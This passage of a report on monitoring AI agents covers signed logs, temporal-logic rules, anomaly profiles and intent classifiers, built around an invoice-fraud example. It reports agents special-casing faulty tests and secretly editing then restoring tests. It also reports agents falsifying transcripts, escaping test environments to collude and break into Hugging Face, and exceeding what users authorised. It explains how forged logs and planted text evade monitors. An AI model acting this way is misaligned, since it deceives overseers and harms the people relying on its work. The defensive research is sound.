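Suppose someone later edits the second entry to say that clerk 12 approved the change. The entry's number rises to 9,927 and its fingerprint becomes 376, which does not match the stored 364. If the forger also replaces the 364 with 376, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because 7 × 376 + 9,915 is 12,547, which gives 547 instead of 463.

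A forger who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint and produce a consistent chain that ends in 547. The company therefore needs a copy of the original final fingerprint, 463, somewhere the agent cannot write, or a digital signature on it made with a key the agent does not have. Either would also reveal a deletion of the last entry, which the chain alone would not show because the remaining entries still match. Real systems use much stronger hashes than this toy version, in which a forger could add 1,000 to an entry's number without changing any fingerprint.

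In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested a signed record of this kind on coding agents. Each agent worked in a sealed container, while a program outside it signed an entry for every tool call. In one demonstration, a scripted agent rewrote its own transcript to hide two calls, but the signed record still contained them. Ghosh then deleted four entries from the signed record and updated the accompanying list of hashes to match. Verification failed, as it should.

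The main experiments used programming tasks in which a visible test required a wrong answer, so any agent that passed had cheated. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. In every case, the agent cheated by writing code specifically to satisfy the faulty test.

In three runs, Sonnet also rewrote a test, ran it and restored the original. The finished files looked untouched, and only the signed record showed the edits. An accounts-payable agent could similarly change Harlow's bank details, make the payment and change the details back. A clerk who checked the vendor file that evening would find the correct account, ending 2207.

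Even a sound record needs a monitor that can recognise cheating in it. Fixed rules applied to the record and the changed files caught 27 of 55 cheats, while an AI judge caught all 55. The judge did equally well with only the agent's final report, because the agent disclosed the cheat every time Ghosh asked for a report. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had disclosed it in none of 52 cases. UK AISI's models were much less candid about cheating, so a company should treat such admissions as useful but not rely on them. The fixed rules, however, caught attempts to use the network that the judge missed, and Ghosh recommends giving the judge the signed record.

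Ghosh also ran Sonnet on 40 tasks with its transcript stored in a file it could edit. Sonnet never edited or looked at the file, so the result is little evidence of what a model would do if it had a reason to look.

### Telling the agent about the record

Ghosh also measured whether telling Sonnet that somebody would check its work reduced cheating. The same 60 impossible tasks ran with different sentences added to the agent's instructions:

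| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

With the sentence about recording, Sonnet stopped cheating on 16 tasks and did not start cheating on any. If the sentence had no effect, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 16 being away from cheating would be 1 in 2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. On the possible versions of the tasks, Sonnet still solved 28 or 29 out of 30 in every condition for which Ghosh compared the same tasks.

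A notice would be of little use if the agent just cheated through an unrecorded tool instead, so Ghosh gave Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, and never through that tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return to the original level of cheating, but it could easily have missed a smaller shift.

The plain instruction worked best although it mentioned no observer, so the prospect of being caught may not explain the results. For the payment agent, a sensible first step would be to add "do not change bank details" to its instructions and mention the recording. Both are easy to add, but the evidence comes from one model and one kind of cheating, and a prompt injection might override either sentence. Mentioning the monitoring may also have a drawback, since agents in OpenAI's tests wrote less reasoning when told about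 it.

### Reading runs together

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

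The agents divided the work. One found working credentials and posted them, and others used them. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Someone who read only one of those runs might have seen a strange experiment and a failed task, with little sign of the experiment's purpose.

Recording which agent started which would not have been enough to connect these runs, because the agents came from separate tests. They shared an internal software store, which they had turned into the message board. A monitor therefore also needs to group entries by the thing they affect. For example, one payment agent might change Harlow's account at 10:31 and another might pay the invoice at 14:00. Each trace looks fairly ordinary, but sorting the day's entries by vendor puts the two actions next to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same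 difficulty, that no single log holds all the reasoning behind a decision spread across several agents.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that the company had some of the evidence before the attack. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the store, and responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. Many workloads had been sharing one login to the store, which makes it harder to tell which agent did what. OpenAI removed that login from new work and resumed the tests on July 7. The people in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages.

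The break-in then took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. It linked the two the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's store. Hugging Face's records thus helped to identify the attacker. OpenAI has since begun setting up common monitoring of identities, networks and control systems across its research environments.

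The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, mainly to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts the investigators read.

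A hash chain does not protect against entries that were false when they were written. In some of the falsified entries, the command in the transcript differed from the one that ran. Comparing the transcript with the operating system's record could expose such a mismatch, unless the agent had also gained control of the operating system.

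## Writing expected behaviour as rules

Once the company has a record it can trust, it must state what that record should show. The most direct way is to write rules that a short program can check against each tool call. The program gives the same answer every time, and the agent cannot change that answer by arguing. However, someone must express each expectation in terms of events in the record.

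### From lists of tools to time limits

Rules can catch more as they take in more of the agent's history, but the monitor then has to remember more.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the monitor must remember | Effect on the Harlow fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | The agent may use only the tools on a list | Nothing | Stops it only if the list leaves out changes to vendor records |
| Limit on one call | No payment above $10,000 | Nothing | None, because the payment was $7,900 |
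| Link to earlier events | No payment to an account that the agent itself entered | The accounts the agent entered | Holds the payment |
| Time limit | No payment unless a clerk verified the account in the past 24 hours | When a clerk last verified each account | Holds the payment |

Lists of permitted tools are the easiest rules to write, but they have the same limits as permissions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for testing monitors of this kind, uses only permitted tools in its violating test cases, so a list of tools would catch none of them. In one of them, the agent uses a permitted transfer tool with an amount over the limit.

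Some rules also require counting. To enforce a limit of three changes of bank account an hour, the monitor must store the times of recent changes. The simplest logics for statements about the past use only true and false values, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that expressing a rate over a rolling window requires a richer language.

A monitor can check most written policies without tracking several events. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,361 policies that 64 popular software projects had written for their coding agents. A monitor could check 29% of them from a single event, such as one command, and another 38% by inspecting a file. Only 16% depended on several events, though 81% of the projects had at least one such policy. The remaining 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style, which can't be checked with rules about events. Accounts departments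 probably have a larger share of rules about the order of events, since many of their controls require one person to act before another.

### One rule, step by step

The last rule in the table can be written in metric first-order temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time:

□ ∀p. ( pay(p) → ◆[0, 24 h] verified(p) )

The box means "at every moment", ∀p means "for every p", the arrow means "if … then", and the black diamond means "at some time in the past", here within the past 24 hours. Each p is a single bank account belonging to a vendor, and "verified" means that a clerk confirmed the account with the vendor by phone. So every payment to an account must come no more than 24 hours after a verification of that account.

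The monitor needs only a list of accounts with the time of each one's latest verification. In this compliant trace, a clerk phones Harlow Paper the afternoon before the payment:

| Time | Event | Monitor's list afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 15:00 | Clerk verifies account 2207 | 2207: day 1, 15:00 | None needed |
| Day 2, 09:14:02 | Agent reads invoice | Unchanged | None needed |
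| Day 2, 09:14:15 | Agent asks to pay account 2207 | Unchanged | Allow: verified 18 hours ago |

The violating trace begins with the same phone call:

| Time | Event | Monitor's list afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 15:00 | Clerk verifies account 2207 | 2207: day 1, 15:00 | None needed |
| Day 2, 10:31:49 | Agent reads email about new bank details | Unchanged | None needed |
| Day 2, 10:31:55 | Agent changes Harlow's account to 9915 | Unchanged | None needed |
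| Day 2, 10:32:04 | Agent asks to pay account 9915 | Unchanged | Hold: 9915 is not on the list |

If p were just "Harlow Paper", the phone call on day 1 would count as verification for the payment to 9915, and the fraud would succeed. The monitor would also hold a payment to 2207 at 15:01 on day 2, because the verification would have expired. It can delete entries once they are more than 24 hours old, so its list never grows beyond one day's verifications.

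As written, though, the rule takes too much time to follow if clerks verify accounts by phone. If the day's 1,000 payments went to 1,000 different vendors and each call took ten minutes, clerks would spend about 167 hours a day on the phone. A less demanding rule requires only that the vendor's account has not changed since a clerk last verified it. The monitor then keeps one yes-or-no entry per vendor, which becomes "yes" when a clerk verifies the account and "no" when the account changes. The monitor would still hold the Harlow payment, and clerks would only have to phone about new or changed accounts. The 24-hour version makes more sense where a computer can do the verification.

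### What a monitor can guarantee by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and stop the system before a bad one. Because the monitor must decide from the steps taken so far, every violation of such a policy must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. These policies require that "nothing bad happens" and are called safety properties. The payment rule is one, because a payment to an unverified account breaks it whatever the agent does next.

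"The invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can prove a violation. However many days pass without a payment, the agent could still pay tomorrow. Stopping the agent would not help, because a stopped agent never pays. In Schneider's similar example from commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

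A deadline only partly solves the problem. If the rule is "pay within 30 days", the monitor can detect a violation on day 31 but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In the paper's examples, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, but not a rule that a delivery must follow a request within three time units. The monitor can enforce the 24-hour payment rule because it can block the payment, and the clock only determines whether the payment is allowed. For the 30-day rule, it can warn a clerk on day 25. The paper also mentions more powerful monitors that can insert actions of their own, but a monitor that paid late invoices itself would need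 the same payment powers as the agent, and somebody would have to monitor it.

Current tools follow the same division. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system that checks the trace so far before each tool call, but checks rules about what must eventually happen only after the run ends.

Schneider's result also means that a monitor cannot enforce policies that depend on comparing runs, such as "a supplier's email must not influence where the money goes". Whether the email influenced the payment depends on what the agent would have done without it, which cannot be determined from one trace. In practice, companies replace such a policy with a stricter one that a monitor can check. The verification rule is one of these stricter policies, but it also holds some payments that no fraudster influenced.

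None of these guarantees covers events that the monitor fails to recognise. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one. Likewise, the payment rule fails if the agent can pay through a refund tool whose calls the monitor does not count as payments.

### Five rules tested on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. Their five rules each required an approval before a risky action. They covered deleting or cancelling things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The researchers ran the rules through MonPoly, an existing program for checking temporal logic, on two collections. These were STAC, with its 483 chains of harmless-looking calls, and AgentDojo, in which agents do tasks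 such as banking while exposed to hidden instructions meant to redirect them.

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o in AgentDojo. In 52.4% of those successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which would have left time to intervene. The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). At that rate, a company that handles 1,000 invoices a day, each in a separate run, would face about 293 false alarms a day. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking.

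The high false positive rate comes largely from the data. In AgentDojo, the user writes only one message, so nobody can approve anything later. The approval condition in each rule therefore had no effect, and the rules fired on every action of a risky type. A list of suspicious keywords would have performed as well. Approvals are more common when the user stays in the conversation. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, users gave permission before the change in 52.5% of runs. The same rules would have much more approval data to use at a company that records its clerks' approvals.

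A more specific rule did better even on the existing data. Instead of flagging every transfer, it flagged only transfers to accounts that had not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking tasks, detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, while the false positive rate fell from 44% to 24%. Those false positive rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the more specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It cannot add any, because it flags only transfers that the broader rule also flags.

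An attacker can defeat the refined rule by planting false text in the trace. When the researchers planted one line made to look like account data, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the attacks it had caught. They fixed this by accepting an account number only from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the change neither reduced detection nor increased false alarms. It would not have prevented Harlow's loss, though, because the agent had changed the vendor record before it paid.

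Rules of this kind also cannot detect harm that depends on what a text means. On R-Judge, a third collection that contains both safe and unsafe runs, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, a barely useful difference. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, where the harm is in the content of the text. A rule can require approval before the payment agent emails a supplier, but it cannot check whether the email reveals a competitor's prices. Some monitors therefore combine rules with a language model.

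MonPoly is fast enough to monitor the payment agent. Even at its slowest in these tests, it processed 52,000 events a second, so it could check the agent's 10,000 daily calls in about a fifth of a second.

### A fast monitor with the wrong signals

A monitor can take almost no time to run and still stop the wrong runs. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested one that took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's model. The monitor withheld the agent's answer when a second tool call had failed or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result.

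Gurram ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks with and without the monitor. A stop counted as correct if the agent got that task wrong without the monitor. Of 475 tasks whose answers a program could check, the monitor stopped 186, and 100 of those stops (54%) were correct. But the unmonitored agent got about 70% of all the tasks wrong, so stopping 186 tasks at random would have been correct about 130 times.

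Both signals measured something other than wrong answers. The search for unsupported numbers also picked up list numbering and parts of dates. Failed calls were common mainly because the test set-up did not tell the agent which arguments each tool accepted. When Gurram supplied that information, malformed calls largely disappeared and the failed-call signal fired on 2.7% of runs. It also did not detect arguments that were wrong but valid in form, such as the wrong city or patient. It fired on 3.2% of runs in which Gurram planted such an argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. Variation between the paired runs may explain some of the shortfall against random stopping, since even identical runs received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks.

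The Harlow fraud would have triggered neither signal, because every call succeeded and the fraudulent email, which was a tool result, contained the number 9915.

An earlier scoring method, which compared answers with a rough description of the task, had made the monitor look useful. By that measure, the monitor cut wrong answers from 55.8% of tasks to 32.8%. Random stopping at the same rate would have cut them to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucinations in every model that called tools. Judging whether a monitor "reduces errors" requires comparing it with stopping the same number of runs at random.

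### Who writes the rules

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling robots, suggests three ways to produce rules. Experts can write them, people can derive them from existing safety standards, or a company can start with the experts' rules and refine them using records of past runs and mistaken refusals. Accounts departments can take the second approach using the written controls they already have.

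The people who know those controls are rarely programmers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving compliance officers a library of fill-in-the-blank templates, such as one for specifying which actions need prior approval for which agents. These templates should cover many cases, because most policies that organisations care about are simple threshold checks on whether a certain step has happened or a count has reached its limit.

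Filling in the blanks still takes local knowledge. Of the policies that Zheng and colleagues considered checkable, 73.6% left out something that a program would need, such as which command counts as "run the tests". Among policies about several events, 95% did. "Verify the bank details" likewise doesn't specify who must verify them or how.

A language model can do some of the drafting, provided something else checks the draft. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the written policies of an airline and a shop into rules for customer-service agents. A program then checked each draft rule against the available tools and the arguments they accept, and found that 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the shop drafts could not work as written. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every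 tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

Another draft passed those checks but got the policy backwards. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the drafted rule prohibited payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old traces through the rules. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

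The rules that survived these checks reduced violations, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. Among calls that changed something, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before but completed no fewer tasks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules blocked every payment to an attacker's account. They also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because its account number appeared only in the bill. An agent that pays invoices under such rules would refuse to pay every new supplier until a clerk had confirmed the account.

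Drafted rules can also leave things out, which is harder to notice. Yu and colleagues cite results from *AgentSpec* (2025), in which model-written rules for robots had a precision of 95.56% but caught only 70.96% of the unsafe cases. Most of the false alarms occurred because the model had turned vague requirements into rigid rules. No rule, whoever drafts it, covers a danger nobody thought of, which is the main argument for also learning patterns from past runs.

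### Keeping rules up to date

A rule can remain in place after the problem it was written for has gone. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 mistakes by coding agents, then replayed five of them with and without the fixes. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the mistake did not happen even without its fix. These results are only suggestive because they come from one person's files, with three runs per condition.

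A rule that corrects a model's bad habit may become unnecessary if the next model doesn't have that habit. Rules about bank accounts are still needed because they also protect against fraudsters, who will go on sending emails whichever model reads them. It would help to note beside each rule why it exists, which model it was written for, and when to retest it.

A rule can also stop working because the business has changed, for example when a software update renames the payment tool's "amount" field. A prohibition such as "block payments above $10,000" may then never block anything, because the monitor finds no amount to compare. A requirement such as "block payments unless a clerk verified the account" fails more safely, because the monitor blocks the payment when information is missing, and somebody will complain. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer to write rules about confirmations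 and authorisations as requirements.

Changing the rules can introduce contradictions, such as one rule that allows a payment and another that forbids it. *VEPA* (2026), a method for updating rules after observed failures, tests for such conflicts and is meant to preserve decisions that were already correct. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) runs new policies in "shadow mode" before enforcing them, applying them to a sample of real traffic without affecting it. People then examine the cases where the old and new policies give different results. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends logging which version of the rules was in force at each step. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether the monitor missed the Harlow payment or the rule against it did not yet exist.

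## Learning expected behaviour from past runs

A company can have a program learn an agent's expected behaviour from its past runs instead of writing that behaviour down. This method, called anomaly detection, builds a profile of normal runs and flags new runs that depart from it. Its drawback is that how unusual a run is gives only a rough guide to how harmful it is.

### Short sequences of system calls

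*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied this idea to ordinary programs by looking at system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. A long run of a program rarely repeats an earlier run exactly, but short sequences of calls do recur because the calls are at fixed places in the code. The researchers therefore slid a short window along the list of calls from each run and recorded which calls followed which inside it.

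For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 patterns. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With windows of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches with the profile of normal patterns in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons. Normal test messages produced no mismatches because the researchers had added every mismatch from such messages to the profile. They had not yet tried the method on a working mail server, so its false positive rate in everyday use was unknown.

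They also tested a forwarding loop, in which two mailboxes keep sending a message to each other. This is a configuration mistake, but at 1.8% it looked six times as abnormal as the least visible attack.

### The payment agent in windows of three

The accounts-payable agent's normal run, without the housekeeping, has five calls: read the invoice, look up the vendor, match the order, pay, log. A window of three calls fits into it in three positions, so the profile contains three known windows:

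- read, look up, match
- look up, match, pay
- match, pay, log

The monitor then counts how many windows of a new run are missing from that list.

| Run | Calls | Unseen windows |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details changed | read, change details, pay, log | 2 of 2 |
| Foreign invoice, harmless | read, look up, match, convert currency, pay, log | 3 of 4 |
| Wrongful payment in the usual order | read, look up, match, pay, log | 0 of 3 |

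The first run is a shortened version of the Harlow fraud. In the full seven-call version, four of the five windows are unseen (80%), compared with 75% for the harmless foreign invoice. An alarm threshold between those two figures would separate them only by luck, because one new call in the middle of a run makes three windows unfamiliar whether the call is harmless, like converting euros, or harmful, like redirecting a payment.

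The last run shows that harm can also look normal. Suppose somebody entered the fraudster's account number the day before. The agent then reads, looks up, matches, pays and logs as it always does, and the money goes to the wrong account. The windows contain only the names of the tools, so the monitor has nothing to notice. Forrest and colleagues also ignored the details of each call, and they expected to miss intrusions made up of normal calls. (Their profile was slightly more permissive than this one, because it stored pairs of calls at each distance instead of whole windows.)

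Adding detail to the profile helps the monitor detect harmful actions but also causes more false alarms. If the profile records which account each vendor has used, a payment to the account ending 9915 stands out after years of payments to the one ending 2207, but so does the first payment to any honest supplier that has changed banks.

### Profiles that include content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much the details of tool calls improve detection. It scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used tool names and basic metadata, such as the length of each reply, scored 0.64. One that used the text of the arguments and results scored 0.917.

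Even the better detector caught only 37% of attacks that changed a tool's inputs but not its results, such as replacing one account number with another. It caught 87% of attacks that changed both. Zavrak's detector also learned from labelled attacks, which most companies don't have. The lack of labels may matter less than it seems, since *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) reports that a detector needing less labelling did about as well as one trained on labelled faults. The faults that both detectors missed closely resembled normal behaviour.

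*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiles the order and content of an agent's calls, using only a gateway's log. The system works out which tools depend on which, and which can swap places, then splits past runs into short units. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. For an agent that refers patients to hospital departments, one unit might be a referral to orthopaedics, with knee pain and arm pain among its conditions. The monitor flags any new run that contains an unknown unit, or a known unit whose conditions do not hold.

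The researchers tested TraceAegis on this clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests. Half the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls. The other half had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, sent to the equipment division. For the purchasing agent, the same language model (GPT-OSS-120B) did much better with the profile than without it:

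| Purchasing runs flagged | Model alone | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, unfamiliar order | 134 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Abnormal, familiar order | 13 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Harmless | about 7 of 300 | about 18 of 300 |

The last row follows from the published precision and accuracy. A false positive rate of 6% would mean about 60 false alarms in a day of 1,000 invoices, so this profile is better suited to choosing runs for review than to blocking payments.

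TraceAegis's best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the share of abnormal runs caught, and a perfect score is 1. Removing the step that splits runs into short units lowered the clinic score from 0.965 to 0.756 with one language model and from 0.948 to 0.499 with another. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs that an internal team had manipulated, but the paper does not report a false positive rate for that exercise.

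### Learning from planted faults

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on faulty runs as well as normal ones. They began with about 34,000 good runs of agents doing mathematics, programming, web browsing and similar tasks. They planted a fault at a chosen step of each run and had a language model continue from there. Some faults made the task fail, some added pointless loops, and some made the agent carry on when it should have stopped. Because they had chosen the step, they knew where each fault was without anyone labelling it. The method worked for 31,742 runs, and they paired each faulty version with its original to make 63,484 examples.

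They used these to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The resulting monitor, TrajAD, reached an F1 of 81.8%, against 70.4% for the best general-purpose model they tried. It located the faulty step and described it acceptably in 53.8% of cases, while no general-purpose model reached 10%. In the Harlow run, an alarm that pointed to the change of account at 10:31:55 would help a clerk more than one that covered all seven calls.

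The general models were small and had no special training, so the comparison doesn't show that TrajAD would beat a leading model. TrajAD reads the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive justification might change its verdict. On a type of task left out of its training, TrajAD detected faults almost as well as a version trained on that type, but it located only 38.3% of them, compared with 52.5% for the other version.

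A learned monitor should also beat very simple measures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for customer-service runs in which the agent had failed without any error message. Measuring how rare a run's pattern of calls was among successful runs gave an AUROC of 0.619, while counting the steps gave 0.716. Their best signal scored 0.787, but it used numbers the model computes internally, which a company can read only if it runs the model itself. Most of these failures were agents giving up early, so the ranking might differ for fraud. Any company considering a learned monitor should ask how it compares with step counts, since the comparison takes little work.

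### What breaks a profile

Forrest and colleagues tied each profile to a particular software version, configuration and pattern of use, and did not include a way to update it over time. An agent's behaviour changes more easily than sendmail's, because a model chooses which calls the agent makes.

A change of model can make a profile useless. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors to recognise agents with planted malicious behaviour. The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on runs of the model they were trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on other models, which is about chance. Training on runs from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and also telling the detector which model produced each run raised it to 90.6%. Timing varied most between models, though that may partly reflect the providers' servers.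 Sanna compared different models, so accuracy may fall less when the change is only to a new version of the same model.

A company may not know that its model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without announcing it. However, a model's output can also vary between identical requests, and a single failure isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

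New tools and new kinds of work cause false alarms even when the model stays the same. If the company starts buying abroad and 50 invoices a day need a currency conversion, the three-call monitor will flag all 50. Once a clerk has approved the pattern, adding three windows to the profile stops those alarms. What counts as unusual also differs between kinds of work. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter.

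Bad behaviour in the training runs is more dangerous because it causes the monitor to miss similar behaviour later. If the Harlow fraud is in the history, all five of its windows count as normal and the next fraud with the same pattern raises no alarm. The company could require a window to appear in at least 30 of a month's 30,000 runs, which would exclude a single fraud but also some rare, honest work. Bad runs have less effect on profiles based on averages. Naagarajan and Streif's best signal remained useful when about 30% of the supposedly good runs were really failures. But those failures were accidental, so the result is weak evidence about misconduct that someone repeats until it looks routine.

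### When to retrain, and what to check first

The company should rebuild the profile after any change to the model, the tools or the agent's instructions, and when reviewers keep finding that alarms are about legitimate new work. Sanna also recommends retraining every quarter and collecting at least 100 runs before adding a new model. The payment agent produces 100 runs in a tenth of a day, but that would be a small sample. If 1% of invoices are of a special type, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 runs include none of them.

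Retraining should not be an automatic response to a rise in alarms, since the rise may mean that the agent has started to misbehave. The company first needs to know why the runs look different. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, offers a simple measure for comparing an old and a new version of a system:

D = the share of requests for which the two versions choose a different outcome

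Suppose the company replays 500 old invoices through both versions, in a test copy of the payment system, and the outcome (pay, hold or ask a clerk) changes for 20. Then D is 4%, and someone should inspect those 20. Running the old version twice also helps, because a D of 4% might be ordinary variation. In earlier research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. *RADE* warns that D ignores changes in content when the outcome stays the same. Paying 9915 instead of 2207 still counts as "pay", so the company must compare accounts and amounts too.

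Next, it should choose training runs with known good results, such as payments that the supplier has confirmed. Harlow Paper might take weeks to complain about a missing payment, so the most recent runs are the least safe to learn from. Leaving out the last 60 days would exclude most undiscovered frauds, but the profile would be two months out of date.

The rebuilt profile then needs to be tested on old frauds, which it should still flag, and on harmless tasks that were not in its training data. Zavrak's metadata detector scored 0.898 when the training and test runs shared tasks, but 0.640 when the tasks were new.

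*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until a new profile has passed its checks. This is sensible for an agent that moves money, although the company could instead keep the old version running, if the provider allows it, or have clerks approve payments in the meantime.

### Where learned profiles work

Learned profiles suit agents that do the same narrow job many times a day, use a fixed set of tools, run on a model version the company controls, and produce results that later show which runs were good. The accounts-payable agent meets all these conditions. Even for this agent, the profile works best alongside written rules, with people reviewing its alarms and adding a rule for any real danger the alarms reveal.

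Detectors that learn from past runs are a poor choice for a general office assistant or a research agent, whose users ask for something new every day. Past runs are little help in judging whether such an agent's current action is right, and the user's request is a better standard. Zavrak's detector scored 0.917 on a collection with 34 tools but 0.762 on one with 2,084, though the second also had shorter runs and subtler attacks. New agents have no history to learn from, and an agent that runs ten times a month will take years to build one.

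## Judging actions against what the user asked for

Some expectations exist only in the user's request. Suppose the finance manager writes "list the overdue invoices" on Monday and "settle the overdue invoices" on Tuesday. An $8,200 payment to Harlow Paper's usual account would be wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, although the tool call is identical. A written rule about bank accounts would allow the payment on both days, and so would a profile of past runs. To block only Monday's payment, a monitor has to interpret the manager's request, which in practice requires a language model.

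### When agents go beyond the request

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it has already deleted several messages. They were only promotions, so the user lost nothing of value, but the user had asked for advice and had not authorized the agent to decide.

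The researchers built 286 tasks of this kind. Each has an instruction, a description of what counts as finishing, and at least one action that the instruction does not authorise. The test environment did not block those actions, because an agent may be able to do things it has no authority to do.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks were based on 44 documented cases of overstepping, so the rate in everyday use may be much lower. More than a third of the oversteps (36.6%) came in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct safety or privacy harm, so a monitor that looked only for harm would have missed them. Looking only for prompt injections would not have been enough either, because in matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions. Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference.

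A language model can recognise an overstep when it is given a list of forbidden actions. The model that scored these runs had such a list for each task, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs. A monitor in real use has to work out the forbidden actions from the user's request.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic described in March 2026 how it had built such a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The decision has up to four steps:

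1. Claude Code lets safe actions through without a check. Reading and searching files changes nothing, and users can review edits to project files through version control. Commands that the user has already approved also skip the check, but auto mode suspends very broad approvals, such as one for any Python program, because they would exempt the most damaging commands.
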